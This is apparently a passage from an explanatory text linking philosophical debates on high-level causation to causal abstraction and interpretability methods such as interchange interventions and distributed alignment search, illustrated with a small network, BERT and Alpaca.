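Suppose someone tests whether the reading on a thermometer makes people take off their sweaters by turning up the heating. The reading rises and the sweaters come off, but this is a bad test because the heat reaches people without going through the thermometer. In his 2003 book, Woodward excluded such tests by requiring that an intervention on X affect Y only through X, and that it not be correlated with any other cause of Y that bypasses X. We also have to hold fixed the other variables in the model, except those through which X affects Y.

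Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that no intervention on a high-level state can satisfy these requirements. Applied to the network, the argument is:

1. Nobody can change B1 without changing h1 or h2, because B1 supervenes on them.
2. The activations h1 and h2 are causes of Y.
3. They don't affect Y through B1, because they realize B1 and don't cause it.
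4. Anything that changes B1 therefore also affects Y by a route that bypasses B1.
5. So there is no proper intervention on B1 with respect to Y, and B1 doesn't cause Y.

This was unwelcome to philosophers such as Shapiro and Sober, who had hoped that interventionism would protect mental causes from Kim's exclusion argument. Baumgartner's argument needs weaker premises than Kim's. It requires the low-level state to be a cause of the effect, but not a sufficient one, and it doesn't assume that overdetermination is rare. Rejecting the exclusion principle, as Bennett and Horgan do, therefore doesn't answer it.

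Leaving h1 and h2 out of the model doesn't help, because an intervention on B1 must avoid every independent route to Y, whether or not the model includes it. If we relaxed this rule to consider only the variables in the model, we could no longer distinguish a cause from something that merely shares a cause with the effect, as Baumgartner explains in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. For example, turning up the heating would count as an intervention on the thermometer as long as the model left out the temperature of the room.

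### An exemption for realizers

Woodward replied in 2011 that his definitions were not meant for models that contain both a state and its realizer, because such variables aren't independently fixable. This blocks Baumgartner's argument, but if the definitions simply don't apply, they don't make B1 a cause either. Woodward therefore also revised them, adding two exemptions:

- An intervention on X may affect Y through the realizers of X as well as through X.
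- When we test whether X causes Y, we don't have to hold fixed the realizers of X or of Y.

We still have to control for everything else. In the network, we can now change h1 and h2 from (1,0) to (0,0) and hold h3 and h4 fixed. B1 goes from 0 to 1 and Y falls from 0.01 to 0, so B1 counts as a cause of Y.

Woodward defends the exemptions by pointing to normal scientific practice. Nobody would test whether total cholesterol affects the heart by trying to change the total while holding both kinds of cholesterol fixed. No medical researcher would conclude that a drug does nothing just because it can't be given without its chemical ingredients.

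Baumgartner answers that these examples work only because the high-level variable is reducible. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, and the medical researcher assumes that the drug has one route to recovery, described in more or less detail. Nonreductive physicalists think that a mental property is distinct from its realizer, and some think it has causal powers that the realizer lacks. When two distinct properties might both affect an outcome, researchers normally hold one fixed while testing the other. So nonreductive physicalists need a separate argument for exempting mental properties and their realizers from this practice.

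This is a strong reply, but it has little force against B1, which is much more like total cholesterol than like a belief as nonreductive physicalists understand it. Under the mapping, B1 = 0 is nothing more than h1 and h2 being unequal, though it is not identical to the pattern (1,0). By Baumgartner's reasoning, a researcher can therefore treat B1 as a cause, as long as they don't claim it has any power that the activations lack.

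He also objects that the revised definition assumes what nonreductive physicalists set out to show. Two causal diagrams could describe the same person. In one, a decision and the brain state that realizes it both have arrows to a later brain state. In the other, only the earlier brain state has an arrow, and the decision has no effects. To find out which is right, we'd have to change the decision while holding its realizer fixed, which is impossible. Every possible experiment has the same result on both diagrams, yet the revised definition always favors the first. An epiphenomenalist therefore has good reason to reject the definition, because it rules out their view without any experimental evidence.

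Woodward responds that there is no fact about which diagram is right. He holds that causal structures differ only if they differ in what would happen under interventions, so the two diagrams represent the same structure. Baumgartner replies that the arrow from the decision is then just a convention, because one could equally well choose to draw as few arrows as possible, which would remove it.

Baumgartner seems right that interventionism can't provide the experimental evidence against epiphenomenalism that Shapiro and Sober had hoped for. But epiphenomenalists can't get experimental evidence for their view either. They also have to explain what it means for a decision to have no effects if this would never change the result of an experiment. Kim would again answer that the decision doesn't produce anything.

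Another worry is that high-level states might get credit for unrelated effects. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, a book chapter that defends mental causes, discusses a person who is electrocuted while holding an aluminum ladder against a power line. The ladder conducts electricity, but it is also opaque. The realizers of its opacity overlap with those of its conductivity, so if it hadn't been opaque, it wouldn't have conducted electricity either. The electrocution therefore depends on the opacity. The chapter accepts that the opacity is a cause but denies that it explains the electrocution, because the dependence disappears once we hold the conductivity fixed. This answer is reasonable, though many people would rather say that the opacity wasn't a cause at all.

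### The same dispute in causal Bayes nets

The philosopher Alexander Gebharter reached a conclusion like Baumgartner's from the theory of causal Bayes nets. A causal Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of the variables' values. Two rules connect the arrows with the probabilities:

- The Markov condition: once we fix a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its own effects. For example, ice cream and sunscreen sell well on the same days, but if the weather explains this, the correlation disappears when we compare only days with the same weather.
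- Minimality: a diagram contains no superfluous arrows, meaning arrows that we could delete without violating the Markov condition. An arrow from ice cream sales to sunscreen sales would be superfluous if the diagram already had arrows from the weather to both.

Gebharter adds arrows from realizers to the states they realize and applies the same rules to them. In Stern and Eva's reconstruction of his argument (*Antireductionist Interventionism*, 2020), a brain state realizes a thought and influences a later brain state, which realizes a later thought. Fixing the first brain state fixes the first thought. A thought that can't vary can't be correlated with anything, so an arrow from it to the later brain state or the later thought would be superfluous. Minimality removes both arrows, so the first thought has no effects. In the network, fixing h1 and h2 fixes B1, so an arrow from B1 to Y is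 superfluous for the same reason.

Stern and Eva note that the argument doesn't require physics to be causally complete, because the first brain state only has to have some influence on the second. In *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter (2024) says the most threatening objection to interventionist accounts of mental causation is one built from his own and Baumgartner's arguments.

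Stern and Eva accept that the arrow is missing from this diagram, but deny that this means the thought has no effects. Their example is a birth control pill that directly raises the risk of thrombosis but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is another risk factor. If these two influences cancel out exactly, the pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated, so a diagram with only those two variables has no arrow. If we add pregnancy to the diagram, the arrow from the pill to thrombosis appears. The pill is a cause whichever diagram we use, so a cause doesn't need an arrow, or a chain of arrows, to its effect in every suitable diagram. Stern and Eva think it needs one in at least one of them.

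This helps show that the thought is a cause only if some suitable diagram leaves out its realizer. A diagram normally has to include every common cause of its variables. If it left out the weather, for example, ice cream sales would seem to affect sunscreen sales. Gebharter could say that realizers must be included for a similar reason. Robertson reports that Stern and Eva instead propose including a variable if it makes a difference. A realizer that makes no further difference once the high-level variable is fixed can be left out.

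The argument therefore depends again on conditional irrelevance. If we consider only activations that inputs can produce, it makes no difference whether B1 = 0 is realized by (1,0) or (0,1), so we can leave out h1 and h2 and draw an arrow from B1 to the answer. If we also consider (1,1) and keep the original mapping, the choice of realizer does make a difference, so we have to include h1 and h2 and remove the arrow from B1. Exceptions are thus more serious here than for Robertson. If we apply the rule strictly, redness does not cause Sophie to peck if there is even one red wavelength that she ignores.

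### What each side has to accept

People who keep high-level causes have to exempt realizers from the controls they apply to all other variables, and accept that no experiment can separate the contribution of a high-level state from that of its realizer. Baumgartner points out that, under the revised definition, a high-level state directly affects only the first low-level events outside its realizer, and its influence then follows the same path as the realizer's. In the network, B1 directly affects the second layer. If we hold g1 to g4 fixed, changing B1 no longer changes Y. This gives little support to the view that mental states have causal powers of their own.

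People who insist on the original definition face the same objection as Kim, because temperature and h1 = 1 also supervene on lower-level states and would lose their effects too. They can reply, as Kim did, that these properties are reducible and so remain causes. That leaves Kim's choice for mental states, which must be either reducible or epiphenomenal.

A researcher who claims that B1 caused the "no" can accept reduction without giving up much, because B1 is only a fact about h1 and h2. But they still have to show that its realizers are interchangeable. In the small network we can check this by hand, because there are only a few patterns to try and we know which units to look at.

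## Causal abstraction: when a high-level causal model is true of a low-level system

Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance deals with one high-level variable and one effect at a time. But the claim that a network compares the first pair, then the second pair, and then the two results is about several variables and how they depend on each other. It is correct only if a whole high-level causal model fits the network. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a model fits.

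### Two routes to the same place

The theory's basic definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Under their definition, two causal models can both describe one system only if their predictions about the effects of interventions agree. For example, a gas can be described by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure.

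Total cholesterol fails this test too. Some diet studies found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found that raising it reduced heart disease. In a model that contains only the total, a diet that raises the harmful kind of cholesterol and a diet that raises the protective kind are the same intervention, so the model can't be right about both.

The definition uses two translations between a low-level model L and a high-level model H. The mapping, written τ (tau), translates low-level states into high-level states. A second function, ω (omega), translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. H is an exact transformation of L if this equation holds for every low-level intervention i that ω covers:

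τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L_i is the low-level model after the intervention, and "Run" means working out the values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the low-level model, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the high-level model and run that model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, say the two results must be the same. For cholesterol they aren't, because the right side gives one result for both diets and the left side gives two.

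Rubenstein and colleagues stated the condition for models that include chance, where the two routes must lead to the same probabilities. The version above leaves out probabilities because a network's activations are fully determined.

They also restrict ω in two ways. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that the high-level model includes only interventions that someone could carry out. And if one low-level intervention consists of another plus further changes, their translations must be related in the same way. For example, someone who has removed one light bulb can go on to remove a second. Without this rule, leaving the low-level system alone could count as intervening on the high-level one.

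When all this holds, Rubenstein and colleagues say, we can treat the high-level variables as causal entities and not just as functions of the "truly" causal ones below them. They think a statement such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only then. They reason that we can then work out the effects of heating a gas from temperature and pressure alone, and get the same result as if we had tracked every molecule. This is a reason to call temperature a cause in Woodward's sense, though not in Kim's.

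### When unrelated models pass the test

Beckers and Halpern showed that this first definition is too permissive. In one of their examples, two models have the same two variables, X1 and X2. X2 copies X1 in the first model but does not depend on X1 in the second. Suppose we consider only interventions that set X1 in the first model and interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω translates "set X1 to 0" as "set X1 and X2 to 0", the models give the same results under every intervention considered. Each is then an exact transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in the first.

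The problem is that we were free to choose ω, so Beckers and Halpern derive it from τ. A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if τ maps the low-level states it leaves possible to exactly the states that some high-level intervention leaves possible. In the example, τ leaves X1 and X2 unchanged, so the low-level intervention "set X1 to 0" can only correspond to the high-level intervention "set X1 to 0", and the two models then disagree. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every high-level state, so that every possibility in the high-level model has a low-level counterpart.

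Many low-level interventions then have no high-level counterpart. For example, an election might have 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level model that contains only each group's total. Fixing all the votes in a group fixes its total, but fixing one vote doesn't, because the total still depends on the other 32. Similarly, setting h1 to 0 in the small network has no counterpart in the circuit, because B1 still depends on h2.

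### Ignoring and merging variables

Constructive abstraction is the strictest relation that Beckers and Halpern define, and they expect it to be the most useful in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as central, as "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion, and as particularly useful for AI models.

To build a constructive abstraction, we sort the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, and ignore any variables left over. For each group, we specify which patterns of values correspond to which value of the high-level variable. These choices determine both τ and ω, since setting a whole group to a pattern counts as setting its high-level variable to the corresponding value. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if the equation holds for this τ and ω.

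Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, prove that three simple steps are enough to carry out any grouping of this kind. These are the steps from the small network to the circuit:

| Step | In the small network | Variables left |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore variables | Leave out g1 to g4 and calculate Y directly from h1 to h4 | 9 |
| Merge variables | Treat h1 and h2 as one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and do the same with h3 and h4 | 7 |
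| Merge values | Count (1,0) and (0,1) as the same value, "differs", and (0,0) as "matches"; count Y = 0 as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no" | 7 |

The last step involves multiple realization, because the patterns we merge all realize the same high-level value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare this step to Yablo's pigeon example, in which we can merge the shades of red into one value. We can always try such a merger, but the equation fails if the merged patterns have different effects on the other high-level variables.

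Exact transformations can also be chained. If the circuit is an exact transformation of the network, and the network is an exact transformation of the chip it runs on, then the circuit is also an exact transformation of the chip. So we can make a high-level causal claim without first finding a lowest level. Rubenstein and colleagues are willing to say that there is no lowest level and that no model is the correct one.

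### The check on the small network

We use the same mapping as before, except that B1 and B2 now have values only for the patterns that the sixteen inputs produce: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Under the definition, we can leave other patterns, such as (1,1), undefined.

When the first pair in an input matches, we can set B1 to 0 in the circuit, as though the pair differed. There are two ways to make this change in the network, writing (1,0) or (0,1) into the first two units, and both must give the result that the circuit predicts.

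| Input | Usual answer | Circuit's answer with B1 set to 0 | h1 to h4 after writing | g1 to g4 | Y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | yes | no | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (1,1,0,0) | yes | no | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (1,1,0,1) | no | yes | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| (1,1,0,1) | no | yes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

To prove that the two models always agree, let s be h1 + h2 and let t be h3 + h4. Then g1 + g2 is the difference between s and t, g3 is s and g4 is t, so:

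Y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

For the patterns that have a translation, s and t are each 0 or 1. Y is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they aren't. B1 is 1 exactly when s is 0, and B2 is 1 exactly when t is 0, so C is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal. That is the circuit's rule for C, and it holds whether the patterns came from the input or from an intervention. If nobody intervenes on h1 and h2, they are both 0 exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, which is the circuit's rule for B1. The same goes for B2.

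The network has sixteen inputs, and we can leave each of the two pairs of units alone or set it to one of three patterns. The proof therefore covers 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 experiments. The only other option is to set Y directly, which just sets C. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked their larger, three-shape network by computer. That network has 81 inputs, and an experiment that sets both intermediate variables uses three of them, one to run the network and two to supply the activations, so there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations.

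### What the circuit can and can't predict

Because the relation holds, we can use the circuit to answer what-if questions about the network, as well as to predict its sixteen ordinary answers. For example, setting B1 to 0 and reading off C gives the answer the network would have produced if it had registered the first pair as different. The mapping lists the patterns to write into h1 and h2 to make this change in the network.

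"B1 = 0 caused the 'no'" can be true of the network in this sense. However, setting B1 consists of writing a pattern into h1 and h2, so the definition includes the exemption for realizers that Baumgartner objected to.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen inputs and interventions. The network accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. If we give it (300,0,1,0), both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes". But s is 300 and t is 1, so Y is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and the network answers "no". In general, it goes wrong on two differing pairs whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other, which none of the 256 experiments would have revealed.

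Interventions can cause the same failure. Counting every pattern except (0,0) as B1 = 0 deals with (1,1), but someone could still write (300,0) into the first two units while the second pair differs, and the circuit would again make the wrong prediction. A researcher who multiplies an activation by a large number could easily leave the range in which a high-level model holds.

The relation also allows more than one correct high-level model. For example, we could ignore h1 to h4 and group g1 to g4 into a single variable, D, that is 1 if exactly one pair differs. The answer is "no" when D is 1 and "yes" when D is 0. This model passes the same kind of check as the circuit, because each pattern that inputs produce in the second layer has the right effect on Y. The two models don't conflict, since the circuit describes the first layer and the new model describes the second. Rubenstein and colleagues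 gave no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and we don't need one for these two. It would be more worrying if two models gave different accounts of the same units.

### Describing the same state in other variables

In a trained network, information about different high-level variables overlaps in the same units, so sorting the units into separate groups often won't work. We may first have to describe the same activations using a new set of variables, which is called a translation.

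A translation matches each state in the old variables with exactly one state in the new ones, so it loses no information. For example, a map can give a town's position as distances east and north, or as distances along axes that point northeast and northwest, and anyone can calculate either pair of numbers from the other.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. Two units in the middle hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

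- y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2
- y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

| x1, x2 | y1, y2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1 |

Neither unit holds x1 by itself. But apart from rounding, 0.94·y1 − 0.34·y2 always equals x1, and 0.34·y1 + 0.94·y2 always equals x2. If we use these two quantities as our variables, each corresponds to a single input and we can treat it as its own group.

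Interventions change too. Suppose both inputs are 1. To change the stored value of x1 to 0 without affecting x2, we have to move the units from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94), which alters both. If we changed only y1 to 0.34, the stored value of x2 would fall from 1 to about 0.68. In general, we translate the units' state into the new variables, set the one we want to change, and translate back. The values we write into the units therefore depend on what the units would otherwise have contained, so this is not the same as holding them at fixed values.

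Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow these more general interventions if they behave like ordinary settings of variables in two ways. The order of two interventions on different variables must not matter, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. An operation that flips a variable's value fails the second condition, because flipping twice restores the original value instead of giving the same result as flipping once. Interventions that come from a translation always meet both conditions.

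Geiger and colleagues combine the two ideas in what they call abstraction-under-translation, which means translating the low-level model and then building a constructive abstraction of the result. This was necessary for the network that learned the matching task in the 2023 experiment, because the researchers couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2 until they rotated the activations of a layer.

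### What does 90 percent agreement mean?

A high-level model rarely agrees exactly with a low-level system unless someone designed the example that way. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful. Their main example is a climate model whose low-level variables are wind speeds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues had found a much simpler high-level model in such data, and one of its states matched El Niño. The simpler model's predictions were informative but only approximately right.

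If the two sides of the equation differ, we can measure by how much. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that this requires choosing how to score the difference between two high-level states, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the scores. For example, suppose the low-level model adds whole numbers and the high-level model adds only their tens. For 17 + 15, the high-level model adds 10 and 10 and gets 20 instead of 30, the tens in the true sum of 32. It's wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues use the largest error, which is 10.

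A common measure of how well a high-level model describes a neural network is the share of interventions after which the two give the same output. A share of 90 percent would not mean that B1 is 90 percent of a cause, and the number depends heavily on which interventions we tried.

We can see this in the small network under the old mapping, which gives B1 the value 1 when h1 and h2 are both 1. The circuit is then wrong whenever a test sets those units to (1,1) and right otherwise. Agreement is 90 percent if a tenth of the tests use (1,1), 75 percent if a quarter do, and 100 percent if none do. The network is the same in all three cases, and the circuit fails under the largest-error measure in the first two.

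We also need to know how well a worthless mapping would do. Suppose we match B1 with units that have no effect on anything. Writing patterns into them never changes the network's answer, so the circuit's prediction is wrong whenever a test changes B1 and right otherwise. If half the tests change B1, agreement is 50 percent, but if only a tenth do, it is 90 percent. High agreement is therefore good evidence only if the circuit predicts a changed answer in many of the tests.

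Suppose the tests were fair and agreement is still 90 percent. The network is deterministic, so the remaining 10 percent are particular inputs and interventions for which the high-level model is wrong. If we can identify them, we can limit the claim to the rest, where it is exactly true. If we can't, we know that the high-level model is usually right in conditions like those of the tests, but not whether it is right about a given case. Whether this is good enough depends on what the model is for. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note, safety may require a perfect fit for some inputs and not for others.

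We could also build the exceptions into the high-level model. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as a match and so gives a wrong answer. A circuit in which B2 has the same exception would fit perfectly. But Geiger and colleagues think the simpler circuit may explain more, because it lets us say that the network answered wrongly by misrepresenting the pair as matching. With the exception built in, B2 no longer means "the second pair matches", so its value for that pair no longer counts as an error.

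This is reasonable when the network gets the task wrong. If it answers every ordinary input correctly and behaves differently from the circuit only under interventions, there is no wrong answer to explain, and the better conclusion is that the circuit misdescribes how the network works.

### Implementing an algorithm

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods. Philosophers have long asked what makes it true that a brain or machine uses one algorithm and not another. An early proposal was that a system runs an algorithm if we can match its physical states with the algorithm's states so that the steps correspond. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in the matching, almost any object would count as running almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations to one another as the algorithm's parts.

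Geiger and colleagues make this precise by proposing that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. By this standard, the small network implements the three-gate circuit, and no translation is needed. The definition relates two causal models, so applying it to a physical object requires a causal model of that object. We already have one for an artificial network but would have to discover one for a brain.

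They test the proposal on a circuit that solves the same task in an odd way. One gate, D2, computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output C copies it. Another gate, D1, computes whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses its output. Most people would say that this circuit doesn't solve the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. Changing D1 has no effect on the answer, so D1 can't correspond to B1 as things stand.

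However, the recipe fits with a translation. Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. In ordinary runs, B2 is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. To set B1 to 0, we hold D1 at 0 and replace the function that computes D2 with one that outputs 1 exactly when the second pair differs. C then changes exactly as the recipe predicts.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the recipe if translations like this one are allowed. One might object that the intervention rewires the circuit to follow the recipe, and so can't show that the circuit was following it before. They explain this objection as a judgment about good explanations, since a true claim about implementation may still tell us little about how a system will handle new cases. But under their definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations we allow.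 If we allow all of them, almost any network that solves a task will implement almost any algorithm for it.

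## How high-level causes are tested in neural networks

We could prove that the three-gate circuit fits the small network because somebody had designed the network around it. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which high-level model fits or which activations to match with its variables. Researchers therefore propose a high-level model and test it by experiment.

### Swapping a value between two runs

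The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the value it would have had on a different input. Geiger and colleagues note that other researchers call it activation patching or resampling ablation. To test whether the small network compares the first pair as a separate step, we can do this:

1. Propose a high-level model. Here it's the circuit, in which B1 is 1 if the first pair matches.
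2. Choose where in the network B1 might be. We try h1 and h2.
3. Run the network on a base input such as (1,1,0,0). Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes".
4. Run it on a source input such as (1,0,1,1), and record h1 and h2, which are 1 and 0.
5. Run the base input again, but overwrite h1 and h2 with the recorded values and let the later units compute as usual. Y is 0.01, so the answer is now "no".
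6. Make the same swap in the circuit. B1 is 0 on the source input and B2 is 1 on the base input, so C is 0, which means "no". The network and the circuit agree.
7. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the two agree.

The result is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (base-source pairs on which the outputs agree) / (base-source pairs tested)

For B1 in the small network, there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and the IIA is 100 percent.

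The researcher doesn't need to know that the pattern (1,0) means "differs" to use this procedure, because the source run supplies a realizer of the right value. It also supplies only patterns that the network produces on some input, so we would never write (1,1) into h1 and h2. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines a separate version of the abstraction relation for such swaps, because researchers often can't check what happens for arbitrary values.

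However, the usual score, IIA, uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables and mechanisms, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. Suppose we add to the circuit a gate that compares the first and third digits but doesn't affect C. If we match this gate with a unit that doesn't affect the network's output, no swap changes the output of either the circuit or the network, so the gate gets a perfect score. IIA is therefore evidence only about variables that affect the high-level model's output. Even for those, *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the match on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

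### Why decoding a variable is weaker evidence

Researchers also look for high-level variables with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use that information, or may use it for something else.

The small network has a unit like this. The activation g3 is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs, so a probe could read B1 from g3 without a single mistake. But if g3 played the role of B1, changing it would change the answer as the circuit predicts. Here is what happens when we copy in a value of g3 from an input on which B1 is different:

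| Base input: first pair, second pair | New g3 | Circuit's prediction | Y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches, matches | 1 | no | ReLU(0 − 0.99) = 0 | yes |
| matches, differs | 1 | yes | ReLU(1 − 1.98) = 0 | yes |
| differs, matches | 0 | yes | ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 | no |
| differs, differs | 0 | no | ReLU(0 − 0.99) = 0 | yes |

When B1 differs between the two inputs, the prediction is right in only one case out of four. When B1 is the same, the swap changes nothing and the prediction is always right. The IIA over all 256 pairs is therefore 62.5 percent. The probe would score 100 percent, because it only detects that g3 depends on whether the first pair matches. The swap also tests whether the answer depends on g3 in the right way.

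### Swaps that should make no difference

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also copies activations from one run to another. But it makes only swaps that should not change the network's behavior if the hypothesis is right, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calls them behavior-preserving. For example, we can run the small network on (1,0,0,0) and copy in h1 and h2 from an input that starts with (0,1). B1 is 0 on both inputs, so the answer should still be "no", and it is. This is close to Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance because it checks whether different realizers of B1 = 0 have the same effect.

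The weakness of causal scrubbing is that a hypothesis can pass by never treating two inputs as alike. Suppose someone claims that each of g1 to g4 carries the whole input, and that the output unit takes the first pair from g3 and the second pair from the other three. Causal scrubbing would then let us copy a value into g3 only from a run on the identical input. Nothing would change, so the claim would pass. With interchange interventions, we can copy g3 from a run on an input with a different value of B1. The claim then leads to the same three wrong predictions as in the table above, so we would reject it.

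Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it treats each path through the network separately. A unit can pass its value from one input to one later unit, and its value from a different input to another. This can expose mistakes that ordinary swaps would miss.

### Learning which directions to swap

Swapping single units can go wrong, as in the earlier example of two units that hold x1 and x2 after a rotation. That network outputs 1 if the two units' values add up to more than 1.8.

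Suppose we guess that the first unit, y1, holds x1, and we test this with (1,1) as the base input and (1,0) as the source. Since x1 is 1 in both, replacing y1 with its value from the source should not change the output. But y1 falls from 1.28 to 0.94 while y2 stays at 0.60, so the sum is 1.54 and the output wrongly changes to 0. The other fifteen pairs of inputs give the predicted output, so this wrong guess has an IIA of 94 percent.

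The stored value of x1 is really 0.94·y1 − 0.34·y2, which is a direction in the space of activations. If we swap the value along this direction and leave the rest alone, all sixteen predictions are correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the general operation as:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source

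Here r is the list of activations at the chosen place, and the rows of Q are the directions to swap. QᵀQ·r is the part of r along those directions, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves r unchanged. The formula keeps the base run's activations except along the chosen directions, where it uses the source run's.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds these directions automatically. It starts with a random rotation of the activations and makes swaps in the rotated coordinates for many pairs of inputs. It then measures how far the network's outputs are from the high-level model's predictions and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring them closer, repeating these steps until the match stops improving. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) states that training changes only the match between the network and the high-level model, not either one. If training changed the network too, it might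 teach the network the algorithm we were looking for.

Researchers still have to propose the high-level model and choose which layer to search. In the original method, they also choose how many directions to assign to each variable.

### A learned relation and a stored pair of words

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced DAS and tested it on the same-or-different task. The three-layer network had learned the task perfectly, including for objects it had not met in training. The researchers compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task. These are the best scores that DAS found in each layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

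| Variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

When the researchers instead searched layer 1 for groups of single neurons that held both comparisons, the best score was 0.60. Converting the learned rotation to the nearest grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.73. Someone who looked only at single neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compare the pairs.

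The result supports the claim that, for objects of the kind tested, the network first computes whether each pair matches and then uses both results to answer. The second row is consistent with this because, in its model, the second comparison happens in the final step. The lower scores in layer 2 would make sense if the network had already started combining the results there, as the small network does. However, these scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to learn the rotation.

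The researchers also tested whether the directions for "the first pair matches" just stored the objects. They searched within those directions for a smaller set that held the first object's identity, but the search scored only 0.51. The network seems to have kept the relation and discarded the objects, at least as far as a further rotation could detect.

The same check had a different result for BERT, an older language model whose task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. DAS found that BERT perfectly matched a model with two variables, one for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second.

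But when the researchers searched within the directions for the second variable, they found the identities of the two words, with a score of up to 0.98. The network stored the two words side by side, and swapping both also swapped the relation between them. BERT's answers depend on the two words in the way the high-level model predicts, but the experiment doesn't support the claim that BERT has a separate internal state for "taxi implies car".

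As a control, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks that got the same-or-different task right only half the time. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were far larger than the input, because there were more random directions to search. Experiments on large language models therefore need controls of this kind.

### Price comparisons in Alpaca

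*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. Each prompt gave a price and two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and Alpaca had to answer "yes" if the price was between the limits and "no" otherwise. It answered 85 percent of the prompts correctly without any special training. The researchers extended DAS to also learn how many directions each variable needs, and tested four high-level models that would answer every prompt correctly.

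| Variables in the high-level model | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two limits, stored together | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first two models fit much better than the others, although 0.72 might look like a good score without a random rotation's score for comparison. The high-level models always give the right answer and Alpaca doesn't, so Alpaca's errors limit how high the scores can go. The model with both limits scored 0.88 on prompts that Alpaca got right and still scored 0.71 on prompts it got wrong, which suggests that Alpaca often uses the same procedure when it fails.

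A more serious worry is that DAS may have found directions that work only for the prompts it was trained on. To check this, Wu and colleagues learned the directions for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested them without further training on prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the original limits. Directions for the model with both limits still had an IIA of 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the prompt, and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

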